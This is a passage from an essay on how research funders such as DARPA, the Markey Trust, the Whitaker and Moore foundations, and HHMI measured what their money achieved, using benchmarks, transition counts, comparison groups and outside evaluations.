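As scores improved, programme managers moved the teams to harder tasks, from sentences about ships to newspaper articles read aloud and then to radio and television news. *Marketplace*, a radio programme about business, provided the material for a pilot test of broadcast news. The lowest error rates were:

| Year | Recordings | Lowest word error rate |
|---|---|---|
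| 1995 | *Marketplace* (pilot) | 27% |
| 1997 | Radio and television news | 16.2% |
| 1998 | Radio and television news | 13.5% |

*Measurements in Support of Research Accomplishments*, an account by NIST staff, gives the 1995 and 1998 figures, and *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1998) gives the 1997 figure. The pilot used a single programme, so the fall from 27 per cent is only a rough measure of progress.

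Such scores could give a funder a good signal, within a year or two, of which method to back. Dragon, which used hidden Markov models, had early success in 1974, but ARPA's targets gave nobody a reason to act on it. Soon after 1984, teams showed on shared data that these models outperformed the alternatives, and within ten years dozens of laboratories around the world were using them.

Test scores were a much poorer guide to how well a machine would work elsewhere. In the autumn of 1997, when the best system got 16.2 per cent of the words in broadcast news wrong, the best error rate on recorded telephone conversations was about 45 per cent. Researchers at the time estimated that error rates in real use were typically two to four times those on a test. The scores also didn't show how slow the systems were. In the first round, visitors also read sentences to the machines in person, and the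 systems got through only three to five in half an hour. NIST later ran a separate contest for speed. In 1998 the most accurate system took about 2,000 times the length of the recording, but one that took less than ten times its length had an error rate of only 16.1 per cent.

The average could also depend on who was speaking. In *1993 Benchmark Tests for the ARPA Spoken Language Program*, Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues (1994) found that three of the ten speakers in the main test caused unusually high error rates. These three spoke at 165 to 175 words a minute, while the other seven spoke at 115 to 145. Many of the differences between teams were too small to be statistically significant, and a larger test would have given DARPA more information.

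A second test that year asked systems to answer spoken questions about flights. In earlier years a wrong answer had counted as two errors and a refusal to answer as one. If a system's answer is right with probability *p*, answering costs it 2(1 − *p*) errors on average and refusing costs 1. It should answer only when

2(1 − *p*) < 1, or *p* > 1/2.

For 1993 the programme manager decided to count wrong answers and refusals equally. A system with any chance *p* of being right then had a lower expected penalty for answering (1 − *p*) than for refusing (1), and the systems almost stopped refusing. A traveler would probably still rather hear "I don't know" than be sent to the wrong flight, so the change made the test a worse guide to usefulness, at least in this respect.

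For some purposes, though, the word error rate made speech recognizers look less useful than they were. In 1998 NIST tested how well systems could find relevant stories in about 100 hours of news. On a standard scale from 0 to 1, the best search scored 0.567 with perfect transcripts and 0.512 with a machine's transcripts, so search worked nearly as well even when the transcripts had many wrong words.

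The reference transcripts used to score a shared test could also contain errors. In *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022) re-examined a famous test of telephone conversations on which several research systems had supposedly matched human accuracy. After they corrected the reference transcripts and departed from the official scoring rules, even commercial systems could achieve word error rates below 5 per cent. When error rates are this low, a funder comparing two systems may be measuring mistakes in the transcripts.

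The shared test also made DARPA's own contribution harder to measure. In 1993 a French laboratory, LIMSI, had the lowest error rate in the main test, with Cambridge University statistically level. Both were taking part as volunteers. Carnegie Mellon, the best DARPA contractor under the same conditions, was not significantly behind Cambridge. A comparison of funded with unfunded teams would have put the effect of DARPA's money close to zero. Yet the volunteers trained on recordings that DARPA had paid for, and could borrow methods that its contractors had published. The money had probably improved the whole field, including the control group. (On the flight questions the contractors did better than the volunteers, possibly because they put in more work.)

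### Strategic Computing and its military milestones

DARPA started the speech tests as part of the Strategic Computing Initiative, a much larger programme that it planned very differently. From 1983 to 1993, the initiative spent about an extra $1 billion on computing in the hope of creating machine intelligence. In its published plan, DARPA named three military applications: a self-driving vehicle for the Army, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help the Navy manage battles. It then worked backward from each application to the chips, software and dates it would require. DARPA expected the needs of these applications to drive the research.

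By 1987 the Autonomous Land Vehicle could follow a test road at about the speed of a bicycle, but it was still far from usable by soldiers, and DARPA soon ended the project. AI Magazine's special issue on DARPA reports that the vehicle and the Pilot's Associate "did not succeed". In their history of the initiative, the historians Alex Roland and Philip Shiman find significant technical successes but conclude that it never solved the problem of coordinating its many programmes.

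Simple arithmetic shows one reason. Suppose an application needs five new components, and each has a 70 per cent chance of being ready on time. The chance that all five are ready is

0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17,

so the application will probably miss its date even if every research group is doing well. The patron also cannot easily tell from a late vehicle whether the fault lies in the vision software or in a computer that is too slow. A test of speech recognition measured one component, so a bad score pointed to the group that needed to improve.

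The speech teams' systems only had to recognize sentences about ships, while the battle-management group had to build something an admiral might trust. Component tests can show steady progress for years even if the components will not work together, and the military applications were meant to test whether they did. Strategic Computing was arguably right to test whole systems but wrong to fix the dates so far ahead.

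Judgments of the vehicle also change over time. Carnegie Mellon built experimental vehicles with the initiative's support, and by 1995 one of them had steered itself for 98 per cent of a drive across the United States. The university's roboticists were among the favorites when DARPA tried driverless vehicles again.

### Two races in the desert

On 13 March 2004, fifteen driverless vehicles set out on a course of about 142 miles through the Mojave Desert. DARPA had offered $1 million to the fastest team to finish within ten hours, but none finished. Carnegie Mellon's vehicle went farthest, a little over seven miles, before it got stuck on the edge of a hairpin bend.

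A patron looking only at distance would have been right to despair. If the best vehicle could go seven miles on average between failures, and the failures came at random, its chance of covering the course was

*e*^(−142/7) ≈ 0.0000000015,

or about one in 650 million. To have an even chance, it would have needed to go about 205 miles between failures, nearly thirty times as far.

But the failures were not random. One vehicle's brakes locked near the start, and another stopped on a hill because its program gave it too little throttle. Engineers could fix faults like these in a workshop, so the vehicles might improve much faster than the calculation suggests. DARPA's staff could see what had stopped each vehicle. They knew that more than a hundred teams had applied, although the agency was not paying for their vehicles and had announced the race only about a year earlier.

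After the first race, it was sensible to conclude that nobody yet knew whether the task was possible and that finding out would be cheap, since DARPA had not paid out the $1 million prize. The chance of success did not need to be high, because a robotic vehicle was worth a great deal to the Army. A second race so soon would have been harder to justify if the vehicles had stopped because nobody knew how to make a computer tell a bush from a boulder.

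DARPA doubled the prize and ran another race in October 2005. Five vehicles finished the 132-mile course, four of them within the time limit, and all but one of the 23 starters went farther than any vehicle had in 2004. Stanford's car, Stanley, won in just under seven hours.

A special issue of AI Magazine credits the races with leading to the first self-driving cars. There is a direct link, since Sebastian Thrun, who led the Stanford team, went on to lead Google's self-driving car project. But people whom DARPA had employed or funded wrote most of the issue, and German researchers had driven experimental cars on public motorways in the 1990s without any prize. The races probably brought the industry forward by some years, which is still a large return on $2 million. However, the teams and their sponsors paid most of the cost, and a prize might attract few entrants in a field whose researchers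 have no rich university or company behind them.

The desert course had no traffic or pedestrians, so finishing it was little evidence that a vehicle could drive in a city. Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, did not open a taxi service without a safety driver to the general public until 2020. DARPA set a harder test in 2007, on streets with other cars. It later used the format for robots that could help after disasters, in the Robotics Challenge of 2012 to 2015, which had a budget of $80 million. Jackel, who advised on that contest, thinks it led to impressive improvements.

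### Counting transitions

Most DARPA programmes have no finishing line, and the agency's usual sign of success is transition, meaning that the armed services, another agency or industry takes up a result. A Senate committee called for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, to review the Defense Department's record on transition. GAO's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2015) covered 150 programmes that DARPA had successfully completed in the fiscal years 2010 to 2014. GAO could not calculate a reliable transition rate because DARPA had defined and assessed its outcomes inconsistently. According to Nextgov's *Watchdog* (2015), the auditors warned that unreliable tracking could also make it harder for DARPA to plan transitions for new programmes.

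In a random sample of ten programmes, the auditors found that the most important factors in a successful transition were military or commercial demand for the technology and a link to an area in which DARPA had a lasting interest. Both were generally visible when a programme began, so a manager could use them to decide what to fund. The other two factors, working closely with likely users and meeting clear technical goals, appeared only later. Ten cases are too few to establish any of this firmly. A funder that followed these findings too closely would also have trouble starting a field, since there is rarely much demand for something nobody has seen.

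*Transitioning DARPA Technology* (2001), a much earlier study that DARPA commissioned from the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies, tried to count transitions over the agency's whole history. It listed 124 unclassified products that had reached the armed services in forty years, about 50 of them in the 1990s. (It gives the average as 1.6 a year, but 124 divided by 40 is 3.1.) The apparent rise in the 1990s may be due in large part to better memories and records, and the researchers thought they had missed many earlier successes. They counted any product in which DARPA's role had been "substantial", and did not try to work out what would have happened without DARPA.

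Their better method was to start from programmes rather than known successes. They traced 18 programmes that began in fiscal year 1991 and found that 12 (67 per cent) had produced transitions. Their first list of successes from the 1990s had missed half of these 12. If other years were similar, a funder that asked people to recall its successes would have found only half of them.

The 67 per cent transition rate comes from only 18 programmes, so the true rate for programmes like these could be anywhere from about 41 to 87 per cent. Nine of the 18 were unusually easy to transition, because they either put new technology directly into military systems or involved groups of companies that shared the cost. Seven of these nine succeeded, compared with five of the other nine. The researchers also counted products that the military services had adopted into major development programmes but had not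 yet put into use.

Ranka (2019), a former manager who worked at DARPA from 2008 to 2013, gives a far lower figure in *DARPA—Enabling Technical Innovation*, writing that typically five or ten programmes in a hundred meet their goals and pass to users. The Defense Department's special programmes for moving technology into use reported the highest rate of all in a 2013 GAO review.

| Programmes counted | What counted as success | Rate |
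|---|---|---|
| 18 DARPA programmes begun in 1991 | A product adopted in a fielded system or a major development programme | 67% |
| DARPA programmes in general, by a manager's estimate | The programme met its goals and users took up the result | 5–10% |
| Defense Department transition programmes | The project reached its intended users, or in about a quarter of cases went to another organization for more work | Over 70% |
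| 150 DARPA programmes completed in 2010–2014 | No consistent definition | Unknown |

These rates are not really comparable. Ranka's figure is an impression, and he counts a programme as a success only if it met its original goals, which the Potomac researchers did not require. The special programmes existed to move technology into use, and most did not track what happened to a project after it left them. A funder could therefore report a success rate of 10 per cent or 70 per cent by choosing a different definition of success, without changing what it funded.

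Ranka thinks a low rate is acceptable. In his account, a programme fails only when its manager does the job badly, for example by misunderstanding the problem or choosing poor measures of progress. This protects managers who take risks, but it also makes failure hard to see from outside, because the people best placed to judge whether an unsuccessful programme was diligently run are usually the manager's own colleagues.

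Even a well-defined transition rate can't measure the effect of DARPA's money. Jackel recalls that he typically received between five and ten times as many proposals as he could fund. A team of officials ranked them, and the director funded the list from the top until the money ran out. To help estimate the effect of funding, DARPA could have compared the teams just above the cutoff with those just below it a few years later. Each programme would have supplied only a few such pairs, but several hundred programmes could have supplied a useful number.

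In 2001 the Potomac researchers recommended a better system for recording transitions. They also suspected that DARPA had a motive for keeping poor records, because Congress had misread such numbers in the past and often expected too much. In 2015 GAO recommended regular reviews of each programme's transition plans, more training for managers and wider release of technical data. The Defense Department replied that DARPA already discussed transition throughout a programme and that its tailored training suited managers who stayed only a few years. GAO closed all three recommendations as not implemented.

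## Foundations that hired outside evaluators, 1984 to the 2020s

Nobody could send auditors to a private foundation the way Congress could send them to DARPA. A foundation that wanted an outside evaluation of the science it had funded had to invite the evaluators itself and usually pay them.

Warren Weaver had thought it improper to measure what the Rockefeller Foundation's money achieved. Other funders had more ordinary reasons to put off evaluation. The National Research Council's *Funding Biomedical Research Programs* (2006) notes that trustees may see it as complex, slow and expensive, especially at smaller funds. Foundations that planned to spend all their money and close had the strongest reason to evaluate their work, because lessons for other donors were among the few things they could leave behind. Those that planned to continue wanted help deciding what to fund next. In June 2005,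 the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, the NIH, the American Heart Association and several other funders compared evaluation methods at a workshop listed in the National Academies' *Evaluation of the Lucille P. Markey Trust*.

### The Markey Scholars and the people who just missed

Lucille Markey, who owned a racehorse farm in Kentucky, died in 1982. Her will set up a trust for basic medical research and gave it 15 years to spend its money. It spent more than $500 million and closed in 1997. About $60 million went to the Markey Scholars, 113 young biomedical scientists whom the Trust chose between 1985 and 1991. A Scholar who stayed in the programme received between $570,000 and $711,000 over as many as eight years. The money covered the end of postdoctoral training and the first five years as a faculty member.

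The trustees asked the National Research Council whether they had spent the money well and what other funders could learn. A Council committee reported on the Scholars in *Evaluation of the Markey Scholars Program* (2006), nine years after the Trust closed.

The Trust's selection process produced an unusually good comparison group. Universities and research institutes nominated 1,154 people. The heads of the selection committee removed the weaker nominations, and its ten members then named up to 40 finalists a year and voted on them. The 177 finalists who were not chosen, called "top-ranked candidates", had scores so close to the winners' that the committee thought of the two groups as "peas in a pod". Another 209 "competitive candidates" passed the first cut but did not become finalists.

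About ten years after the Scholars took their first faculty posts, the evaluators compared the three groups using CVs, citation records and NIH's grant database.

| | Scholars | Top-ranked candidates | Competitive candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenured, among those in universities | 100% | 63% | 57% |
| Years to tenure | 5.4 | 7.1 | 7.8 |
| Median articles over 14 years | 36 | 30 | 34 |
| Median citations to those articles | 2,475 | 1,426 | 980 |
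| NIH grants in ten years | 3.3 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Years to first R01, NIH's standard grant to an independent scientist | 4.0 | 5.6 | 5.6 |

Neither group of candidates received Markey money, so any difference between them must come from something else, chiefly from the selection committee having ranked one group higher. This gives a rough way to divide the advantage that the Scholars had over the weaker group:

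share present without Markey money = (top-ranked − competitive) ÷ (Scholars − competitive)

For NIH grants the share is (3.2 − 1.9) ÷ (3.3 − 1.9), or 93 per cent. For median citations it is 30 per cent. For the time to a first R01 it is zero, because both groups of candidates took 5.6 years. The award therefore seems to have had almost no effect on how many NIH grants a scientist won, but it may have brought the first R01 forward by more than a year and a half. Scholars said in interviews that the money let them collect enough preliminary data to submit a strong application early, which plausibly explains the earlier R01s.

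The citation gap is harder to interpret. Only 29 top-ranked candidates supplied usable citation data, and two of them came from the first year's competition. The evaluators had career data on 63 of the 177 top-ranked candidates and 64 of the 209 competitive ones. If scientists with successful careers were easier to find and more willing to send a CV, the true gap was wider than the table shows.

Two thirds of the top-ranked candidates had paid for their postdoctoral training with money from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute or a private foundation, and 90 per cent said that lack of funds had not cut it short. The comparison is therefore mostly between Markey money and other funding, which makes the award look less useful than it would compared with no support. But rejection may have hurt the losing candidates, one of whom told the interviewers that it "took the wind out of my sails". If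 so, part of the gap reflects that harm rather than a benefit of the award.

The Scholars' better jobs may have done little for biology as a whole. Of the Scholars in universities, 60 per cent worked at one of 14 leading institutions. The share among the top-ranked candidates was much lower, though the evaluators give it as 24 per cent in a table and 34 per cent in their text. Many Scholars said that members of the selection committee, or speakers at the Trust's annual meetings, had invited them to apply for posts, so the award did help their careers. But a leading department has a limited number of posts, and one that hired a Scholar may have passed over an equally able finalist.

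The trustees wanted half the awards to go to people with medical degrees, although 60 per cent of the nominees had only a PhD, so the committee had to choose some physicians whom it had scored below PhDs it turned down. The physicians went on to publish more articles and win more NIH grants than the PhD Scholars. Physicians and PhDs may publish at different rates for other reasons, but the result suggests that scores near the cutoff predicted little about later success. If so, the finalists were a fair comparison group for the winners.

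The evaluators compared whole groups. They did not use the scores to compare people just above and just below the cutoff, though with about 16 winners a year that comparison would have been small. In their final chapter, the National Academies' *Conclusions and Recommendations*, they accepted that they could not separate the effect of the award from the effect of choosing good people.

The evaluation published in 2006 came too late to change the Markey Trust. By then, the Burroughs Wellcome Fund had already modelled an award on the Scholars programme, and in 1998 another National Research Council committee had recommended similar grants on the strength of the Trust's experience. The selection committee made the judgements that affected Scholars. It read their annual reports and reviewed them more closely when they became faculty members and again two years later. It looked mainly for papers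 that did not depend on a senior colleague and for applications to national funders. It ended two awards early and extended another for only one year, with a review every six months. One reviewer worried that a Scholar had still not applied for competitive money in his third year on the faculty, but found "no strong reasons to discontinue support".

### Ninety-two grants and no data

The Trust's largest programme was its Research Program Grants, which gave more than $325 million to 92 established scientists between 1986 and 1995. The same committee conceded that it could not adequately assess the quality of the science the programme funded or its effect on biomedical research.

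The Markey trustees had prided themselves on asking for very little paperwork. Grantees sent annual reports, but these varied so much that the evaluators could use them only to trace events such as hiring and building work. The evaluators also made 19 site visits and interviewed 12 grantees by telephone. Many laboratories had mixed Markey money with other funds, and some had changed their plans without recording why. Because the Trust was going to close, it never renewed a grant, so no grantee had to make a case for a second one.

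The National Research Council counted 1,744 people supported wholly or partly by the grants, along with $62.7 million of major equipment and $30.4 million of construction and renovation. Awards of $4 million or more supported 3.5 people per million dollars, and smaller ones supported 8.6. The large awards had gone more often into buildings and equipment, and nobody had recorded what either kind produced, so these figures don't show that the smaller awards were a better use of money.

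The freedom was useful. About 30 per cent of grantees asked for extra time at no extra cost, often because they were still looking for the right person to hire, and the Trust let them keep the money until they could spend it well. It could have given them this freedom and still asked each grantee once a year for the names of the people the grant supported and where they went next. The Trust had a usable comparison for a $60 million programme but hardly any evidence on one that cost five times as much. The evaluators urged other funders to plan for evaluation at the outset and to collect data on grantees at least annually for several years.

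### Goals that anyone could check

The Rockefeller Foundation judged its rice biotechnology programme by technical goals, which did not require a hired evaluator. Between 1984 and 2000 it spent roughly $100 million on the programme, brought its grantees together at regular meetings and set goals such as mapping the plant's DNA and inserting new genes into it. Other rice scientists could tell whether a group had succeeded by checking whether its plants carried the new gene and set seed.

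Researchers met the first goal by 1988 and the second by 1990, with up to nine years of the planned support left. Staff could therefore move on to the harder task of putting useful genes into the plant. In January 2000, as the programme was closing, Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer, whom it had supported, published their work on "Golden Rice", whose grains contain a substance that the body turns into vitamin A.

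Meeting a technical goal shows that a field has advanced, but not who was responsible. In 1989 a Japanese company's laboratory reported fertile rice plants carrying an added gene, and in 1994 Japan Tobacco published the method that made such work routine. Companies had their own reasons to work on rice. The Foundation's money probably did more to train people from countries whose farmers depended on the crop, which the list of technical goals did not measure.

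The programme's final purpose was to help poor farmers and the people they feed, which took much longer. In 2021 the Philippines became the first country to approve Golden Rice for farmers to grow, but a court there halted cultivation in 2024. A funder would have called the programme a success in 1990 if it judged by the laboratory goals, but would still have been unsure more than thirty years later if it waited for harvests.

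### Counting departments

The Whitaker Foundation set out to build the discipline of biomedical engineering, which applies engineering to medicine. *A catalyst of the bioengineering field plans its farewell* (Bloom, 2005) reported that the foundation was set up in 1976 with a finite life and would close in 2006 because it had met its goals. It had given more than $700 million by 2004, according to *Biomedical building funded* in the *Campus Times*, the University of Rochester's student newspaper.

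Admirers of the Whitaker Foundation usually cite counts as evidence that it succeeded. The United States had 22 academic departments of biomedical engineering in the early 1990s and later had 80, according to the Philanthropy Roundtable's *Biomedical engineering willed into existence*. The same account credits the foundation with launching the careers of 1,500 biomedical engineers, who invented more than 200 significant products, started more than 100 companies and obtained 278 patents. *Biomedical Engineering and The Whitaker Foundation* (Katona, 2006) is a history of the foundation's thirty years, but Katona was its president and thanked his colleagues there for helping to shape its programmes.

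Whitaker paid for departments, so the number of departments is a good check on whether it got what it paid for. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Biomedical Engineering Program Receives $1 Million Boost* (1997) announced a $1 million Whitaker grant to hire two faculty members, equip a teaching laboratory, pay for fellowships and introduce bachelor's and doctoral degrees sooner. Boston University received $14 million in 2001 and spent five years expanding its department. BU Today's *A milestone for biomedical engineering* reported that opening new shared laboratories was the last task the award required. In both cases, the terms of the grant included much of the growth that an evaluator might later count.

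The counts have some value as evidence. A university that takes a few years of outside money for two professors will usually have to pay their salaries for decades, so it must expect the posts to bring in students and research grants. Departments also employ people who do not fit into an older discipline, such as Beadle's colleague Edward Tatum. Counting faculty posts ten years after the last grant would test whether universities valued the discipline enough to keep paying for it.

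But none of this shows whether the science improved. If 20 engineers who study blood flow leave a mechanical engineering department for a new biomedical engineering department and take their students with them, the country gains a department, 20 professors of biomedical engineering and perhaps 50 degrees a year in the subject, but the research stays the same. Major advances have also come without the discipline. Philanthropy Roundtable's list of the field's achievements includes joint replacement and cochlear implants, which help deaf people to hear. But the English surgeon John Charnley developed the modern hip replacement in the early 1960s, before the Whitaker Foundation existed, and American regulators approved a cochlear implant in 1984, when the field had few departments. Departments may since have helped to improve the devices and spread their use.

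Patents are closer to results, but the total of 278 has no comparison group. That is about one patent for every five people whose careers Whitaker launched, and nobody knows how many the same engineers would have obtained in a department of electrical engineering. In the Markey interviews, 23 per cent of Scholars reported patents or licenses, compared with 32 per cent of the top-ranked candidates and 23 per cent of the competitive ones. A report that counted only the Scholars' patents could have made it seem that the award led to inventions.

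The growth may also have had causes other than Whitaker. The medical device industry was expanding, and in 2000 Congress created an NIH institute for biomedical imaging and bioengineering. An evaluator could estimate the foundation's share by comparing the new departments and degrees at universities that won its large awards with those at universities that applied and lost, over the same years. This would still measure only the growth of the discipline. To judge progress in the science, the evaluator would have to find out whether, for example, artificial joints lasted longer or new devices performed better in clinical trials, and then trace any improvements to particular laboratories.

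### High marks and a closing date

The Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation began its Marine Microbiology Initiative in 2004 to fund research on the bacteria, algae and other microbes that ocean life depends on. According to the Inside Philanthropy article *How a Major Research Funder Decided to Wrap Up its Longest-Running Science Initiative*, the programme director, Jon Kaye, recalled that no other funder was working in the area at the time. The initiative cost more than $240 million over more than 15 years, according to the article.

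Unlike Markey, Moore wrote down what it expected. For the second phase, which began in 2011 with an additional $105 million, it set ten outcomes to reach by 2015 and follow-up outcomes for 2019. The overall goal was to establish "a new paradigm" by finding the principles that govern how marine microbes interact. An outsider could hardly tell when that goal had been met, so the evaluation had to rely on the narrower outcomes.

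The foundation commissioned Science-Metrix, a research evaluation company, to judge the second phase. *Evaluation of the Marine Microbiology Initiative* (2018) drew on six kinds of evidence: documents, an analysis of publications, a survey of grantees, interviews with foundation insiders, visits to grantees, and a panel of experts. Three of the six came from people the foundation employed or funded. The list includes no matched group of marine biologists without Moore money. Such a group would have been hard to assemble because the field was small and the foundation had already picked its leading laboratories.

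The evaluators judged the programme very favorably, finding that it had reached its goals, produced high-quality science and contributed greatly to the field. They also reported complaints that the foundation made unusually large awards, often funded the same scientists again and communicated too little about how it chose people. They thought the "perception of exclusivity" was well founded.

The review arrived in January 2018, in time to inform the decision on what would follow the second phase. The expert panel advised the foundation to keep building on the advances, but the foundation decided to end the programme in 2021 and gave its grantees a few years' notice. Its staff had always expected to close the programme at some point, and they took the high marks as a sign that the time had come. Other funders had also entered the field, including the Simons Foundation, the Schmidt Ocean Institute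 and new programmes at the National Science Foundation. Moore went on to commit $140 million over nine years to a related subject, partnerships between aquatic microbes and other organisms.

The panel and the foundation were probably answering different questions. The panel could see that more money would produce more good science. The foundation also had to ask whether somebody else would now pay, and what the same money could do elsewhere. Its ten outcomes covered neither question, so even a perfect score would not have settled whether to continue. One grantee, the oceanographer Virginia Armbrust, said Moore's support had let her try risky things she could not otherwise have funded. She also had grants from Simons, the National Science Foundation and NASA. Those grants gave her some protection when Moore left, but they also make it harder to tell what Moore's money achieved.

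### Whether hired evaluators are kind to their clients

GiveWell (2010), which recommends charities to donors, argues that researchers who study non-profit programs generally prefer to show them in a good light and tend to choose comparisons that favor them. The Institute of Education Sciences, the research arm of the US Department of Education, advises evaluators to choose a comparison group before a program begins, because those who wait may pick one that gives the result they want, even unconsciously.

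The Markey evaluation shows how much the choice of comparison group can matter. *The Lucille P. Markey Charitable Trust Scholars Program*, an early paper from the evaluation by Isaacs, reported that the average Scholar's articles had attracted 3,500 citations, against about 800 for life scientists at leading universities, which makes the Scholars look more than four times as influential. The final report compared the Scholars with finalists who had missed out, and the averages were 3,808 and 2,007, a ratio of 1.9. Isaacs had said that the better comparison was still to come, and the evaluators published it although it cut the apparent advantage by more than half. They had little room to choose the comparison group, because the selection committee had fixed the list of finalists years earlier.

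The committee's conclusions were more favourable than its tables. It could not separate the effect of the award from the effect of selection, yet it wrote that it "strongly concludes" that the Scholars programme succeeded, and it recommended the programme to other funders as a template. It credited the finalists' success to the Trust's skill in choosing, but that success also suggests that many Scholars would have done well without the award. The committee also wrote that it believed the Trust had met its aim of funding high-risk research through the Research Program Grants, although checking whether the grants were risky was beyond the scope of the study.

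The committee also made a smaller error, probably through carelessness, that favored its client, the Trust. It cited the Trust's 12 per cent acceptance rate for proposals as one sign of the grantees' excellence, and compared it with 47 per cent for NIH's large programme grants and 27 per cent for R01s. The committee's own figures for 1985 to 1995 give lower NIH rates of 37 per cent for programme grants (832 awards from 2,279 applications) and 20 per cent for R01s (28,445 from 139,173). A low acceptance rate is also weak evidence of excellence, since it depends partly on how many hopeless proposals come in.

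The Markey committee had little to gain by flattering the Trust, which had closed years before and could not hire it again. The committee's leniency may have come from sympathy with the scientists who received the money. It urged other funders to adopt the Trust's approach, and the Moore panel urged the foundation to continue. Experts in a field are best able to judge its work, but they also have reason to want more money for the field.

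Moore's evaluators criticized the foundation for exclusivity, as had a previous review of the marine programme and a review of Moore's funding for quantum materials. The foundation replied that concentrating on a few researchers had advanced the field more than spreading the money would have, and that it would explain its approach more clearly. None of the reviews had compared the two ways of spending the money, so the foundation could dismiss the criticism without disputing any evidence.

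## Howard Hughes Medical Institute and the evidence on funding people

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) has no closing date and has funded American biologists in much the same way for decades, so outsiders have been able to study its results while the programme was still running. Most patrons pay a university for a set piece of research, but HHMI hires the scientist. Its Investigators keep their posts and laboratories at their universities, while HHMI pays their salaries and research budgets and helps them buy major equipment. They must spend three quarters of their time on research and are largely free to change its direction. HHMI describes this as funding "people, not projects", a principle that Weaver had followed at Rockefeller. Montanari (2024) reported in *Howard Hughes Medical Institute to limit eligible universities for Investigator Program* that an appointment lasts seven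 years and is worth about $11 million. According to HHMI, Investigators can renew their appointments indefinitely if they keep passing reviews.

### Five papers and a deletion test

HHMI asks for little paperwork. In its 2013 competition, it asked applicants for a research summary of no more than 3,000 words, five publications with a paragraph on the importance of each, and up to 250 words on how an appointment would improve their research. It asked only semifinalists for references.

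At renewal, an Investigator submits a research report, their five most important papers with a short statement on each, and an account of mentoring and other service. The Investigator then gives a talk to a panel and answers questions. The panel is made up of invited experts and members of a standing board of more than 30 scientists, whom HHMI recruits from American universities, foreign research institutes and a drug company. The panel advises HHMI's leaders, who make the decision. According to *How HHMI Evaluates Science* (Stern, 2019), HHMI ignores the number of papers, the journals that printed them and the amount of grant money raised. Limiting the submission to five papers lets the panel read them properly and gives scientists no reason to publish more just to raise their count.

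Reviewers also apply what HHMI calls the "deletion test". According to workshop notes from UC Davis Health, they consider whether the same questions would be answered on a similar timeline without this investigator. Few patrons have posed a counterfactual question so plainly, but this one concerns the scientist's contribution to science rather than the difference HHMI's support makes to the scientist. An outstanding biologist whom NIH would readily fund can pass the test easily. The 250-word statement in the 2013 application came closer to addressing the effect of the money, though applicants had every reason to say that it would help.

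More than 80 per cent of Investigators pass each review, and the median Investigator has support for about 16 years, according to José Luis Ricón, who examined the evidence on HHMI in a long essay on his blog, Nintil. The two figures roughly agree. HHMI used five-year terms until 2017, and at that renewal rate

0.8³ ≈ 0.51,

so about half of all Investigators would pass three reviews and still have support after fifteen years. Investigators have described the first review as rather lax, with panels more interested in whether they had taken on uncertain new projects than in results. Azoulay and colleagues checked this and found that performance mattered much more at the second review. A high renewal rate can mean that HHMI chooses well or that it judges gently, and the rate alone cannot show which.

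HHMI also makes failure easier to bear. Under its *Investigator Phase-out and Gift Options*, a scientist who fails a review keeps the full salary and an unchanged laboratory budget for two more years, with time to look for other money. HHMI may then give the university up to $500,000 of any unspent budget to continue the research. Investigators who have passed at least two reviews can instead skip the next one and request a phase-out of up to five years, but they cannot withdraw the request. This gives people who expect to fail a good reason to leave without being reviewed. The policy is humane and probably makes it easier for HHMI's leaders to stop funding someone, but it also means that the share of failed reviews understates how many people HHMI would have turned down.

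### What HHMI has changed

In 2017 HHMI lengthened its terms from five years to seven, arguing that scientists would take more risks with more time. Since then it has mostly changed who can apply and what reviewers see. Montanari counted 22 Investigators at Stanford and 21 at Berkeley, while 20 other institutions had one each. In December 2024, scientists who had attended an HHMI meeting said that the next competition would be limited to universities with at most one Investigator. HHMI confirmed only that the competition, planned for late 2025, would have a "new focus". Neuroscientist Cory Miller doubted that the limit would change much, because most Investigators had trained in another Investigator's laboratory.

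HHMI now requires applicants to have held an independent faculty post for at least seven years and sets no upper limit. It holds a competition every five years instead of every three, according to UC Davis Health's *HHMI Competitions*. Since January 2026, under HHMI's *Immediate Access to Research*, reviewers have judged the latest preprint of each paper, the version scientists post online themselves, even if a journal has since published it. Applicants may not name journals in their applications or slides. Leaving out journal names removes a signal that reviewers might rely on without reading the paper, and using preprints lets them consider work that a journal has not yet accepted.

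### Hits, flops and new directions

The best-known evidence on HHMI is a 2011 study by Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso in the RAND Journal of Economics. They tested Manso's theory that tolerating early failure encourages risky work. HHMI resembled the tolerant funder in that theory because its first review was lenient and its funding horizon was long. In their account, NIH had short review cycles, fixed deliverables and little tolerance for failure.

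They followed 73 Investigators whom HHMI appointed from 1993 to 1995 and compared them with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prizes early in their careers, often from juries much like HHMI's. The two groups were far from equal at the start, as the ratios Ricón took from the paper show.

| Investigators' average ÷ prizewinners' average | Before appointment | End of career |
|---|---|---|
| All papers | 1.31 | 1.46 |
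| Papers in the most-cited 5 per cent | 1.76 | 2.05 |
| Papers in the most-cited 1 per cent | 2.28 | 2.65 |
| NIH funding | 1.35 | 0.82 |

When an early version of the study came out in 2009, MIT News reported that Investigators had produced twice as many papers in the top 5 per cent as the prizewinners. The Investigators had already been producing 1.76 times as many before HHMI funded them, so the funding doesn't explain the whole difference.

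The economists dealt with this by weighting. They first estimated, for each scientist, the probability *p* that HHMI would appoint somebody with that record. HHMI's administrators had told them that the selectors looked for people who had stepped out of their mentors' shadow and could run a laboratory. The estimate therefore used the number of high-impact papers on which the scientist was last author, the usual place for the head of a laboratory, and the amount of NIH money won so far. It also used gender, degree, career age and type of laboratory. In the usual form of the method, each member of the comparison group then counts with a weight of

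*w* = *p* / (1 − *p*).

A prizewinner with an estimated even chance of being appointed has *p* = 0.5 and a weight of 1. One with *p* = 0.05 has a weight of about 0.053, so 19 such people count as much as the first. The weighted prizewinners then resemble the Investigators on every characteristic used to estimate *p*. The last step compares how much each group changed after the date of appointment, which removes any remaining fixed difference between them.

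| Outcome after appointment | Estimated effect of HHMI |
|---|---|
| All papers | +39% |
| Papers in the most-cited 1 per cent | +96% |
| The same, by a method less exposed to earlier trends | +43% |
| Flops, meaning papers cited less than the scientist's own least-cited earlier work | +35% |

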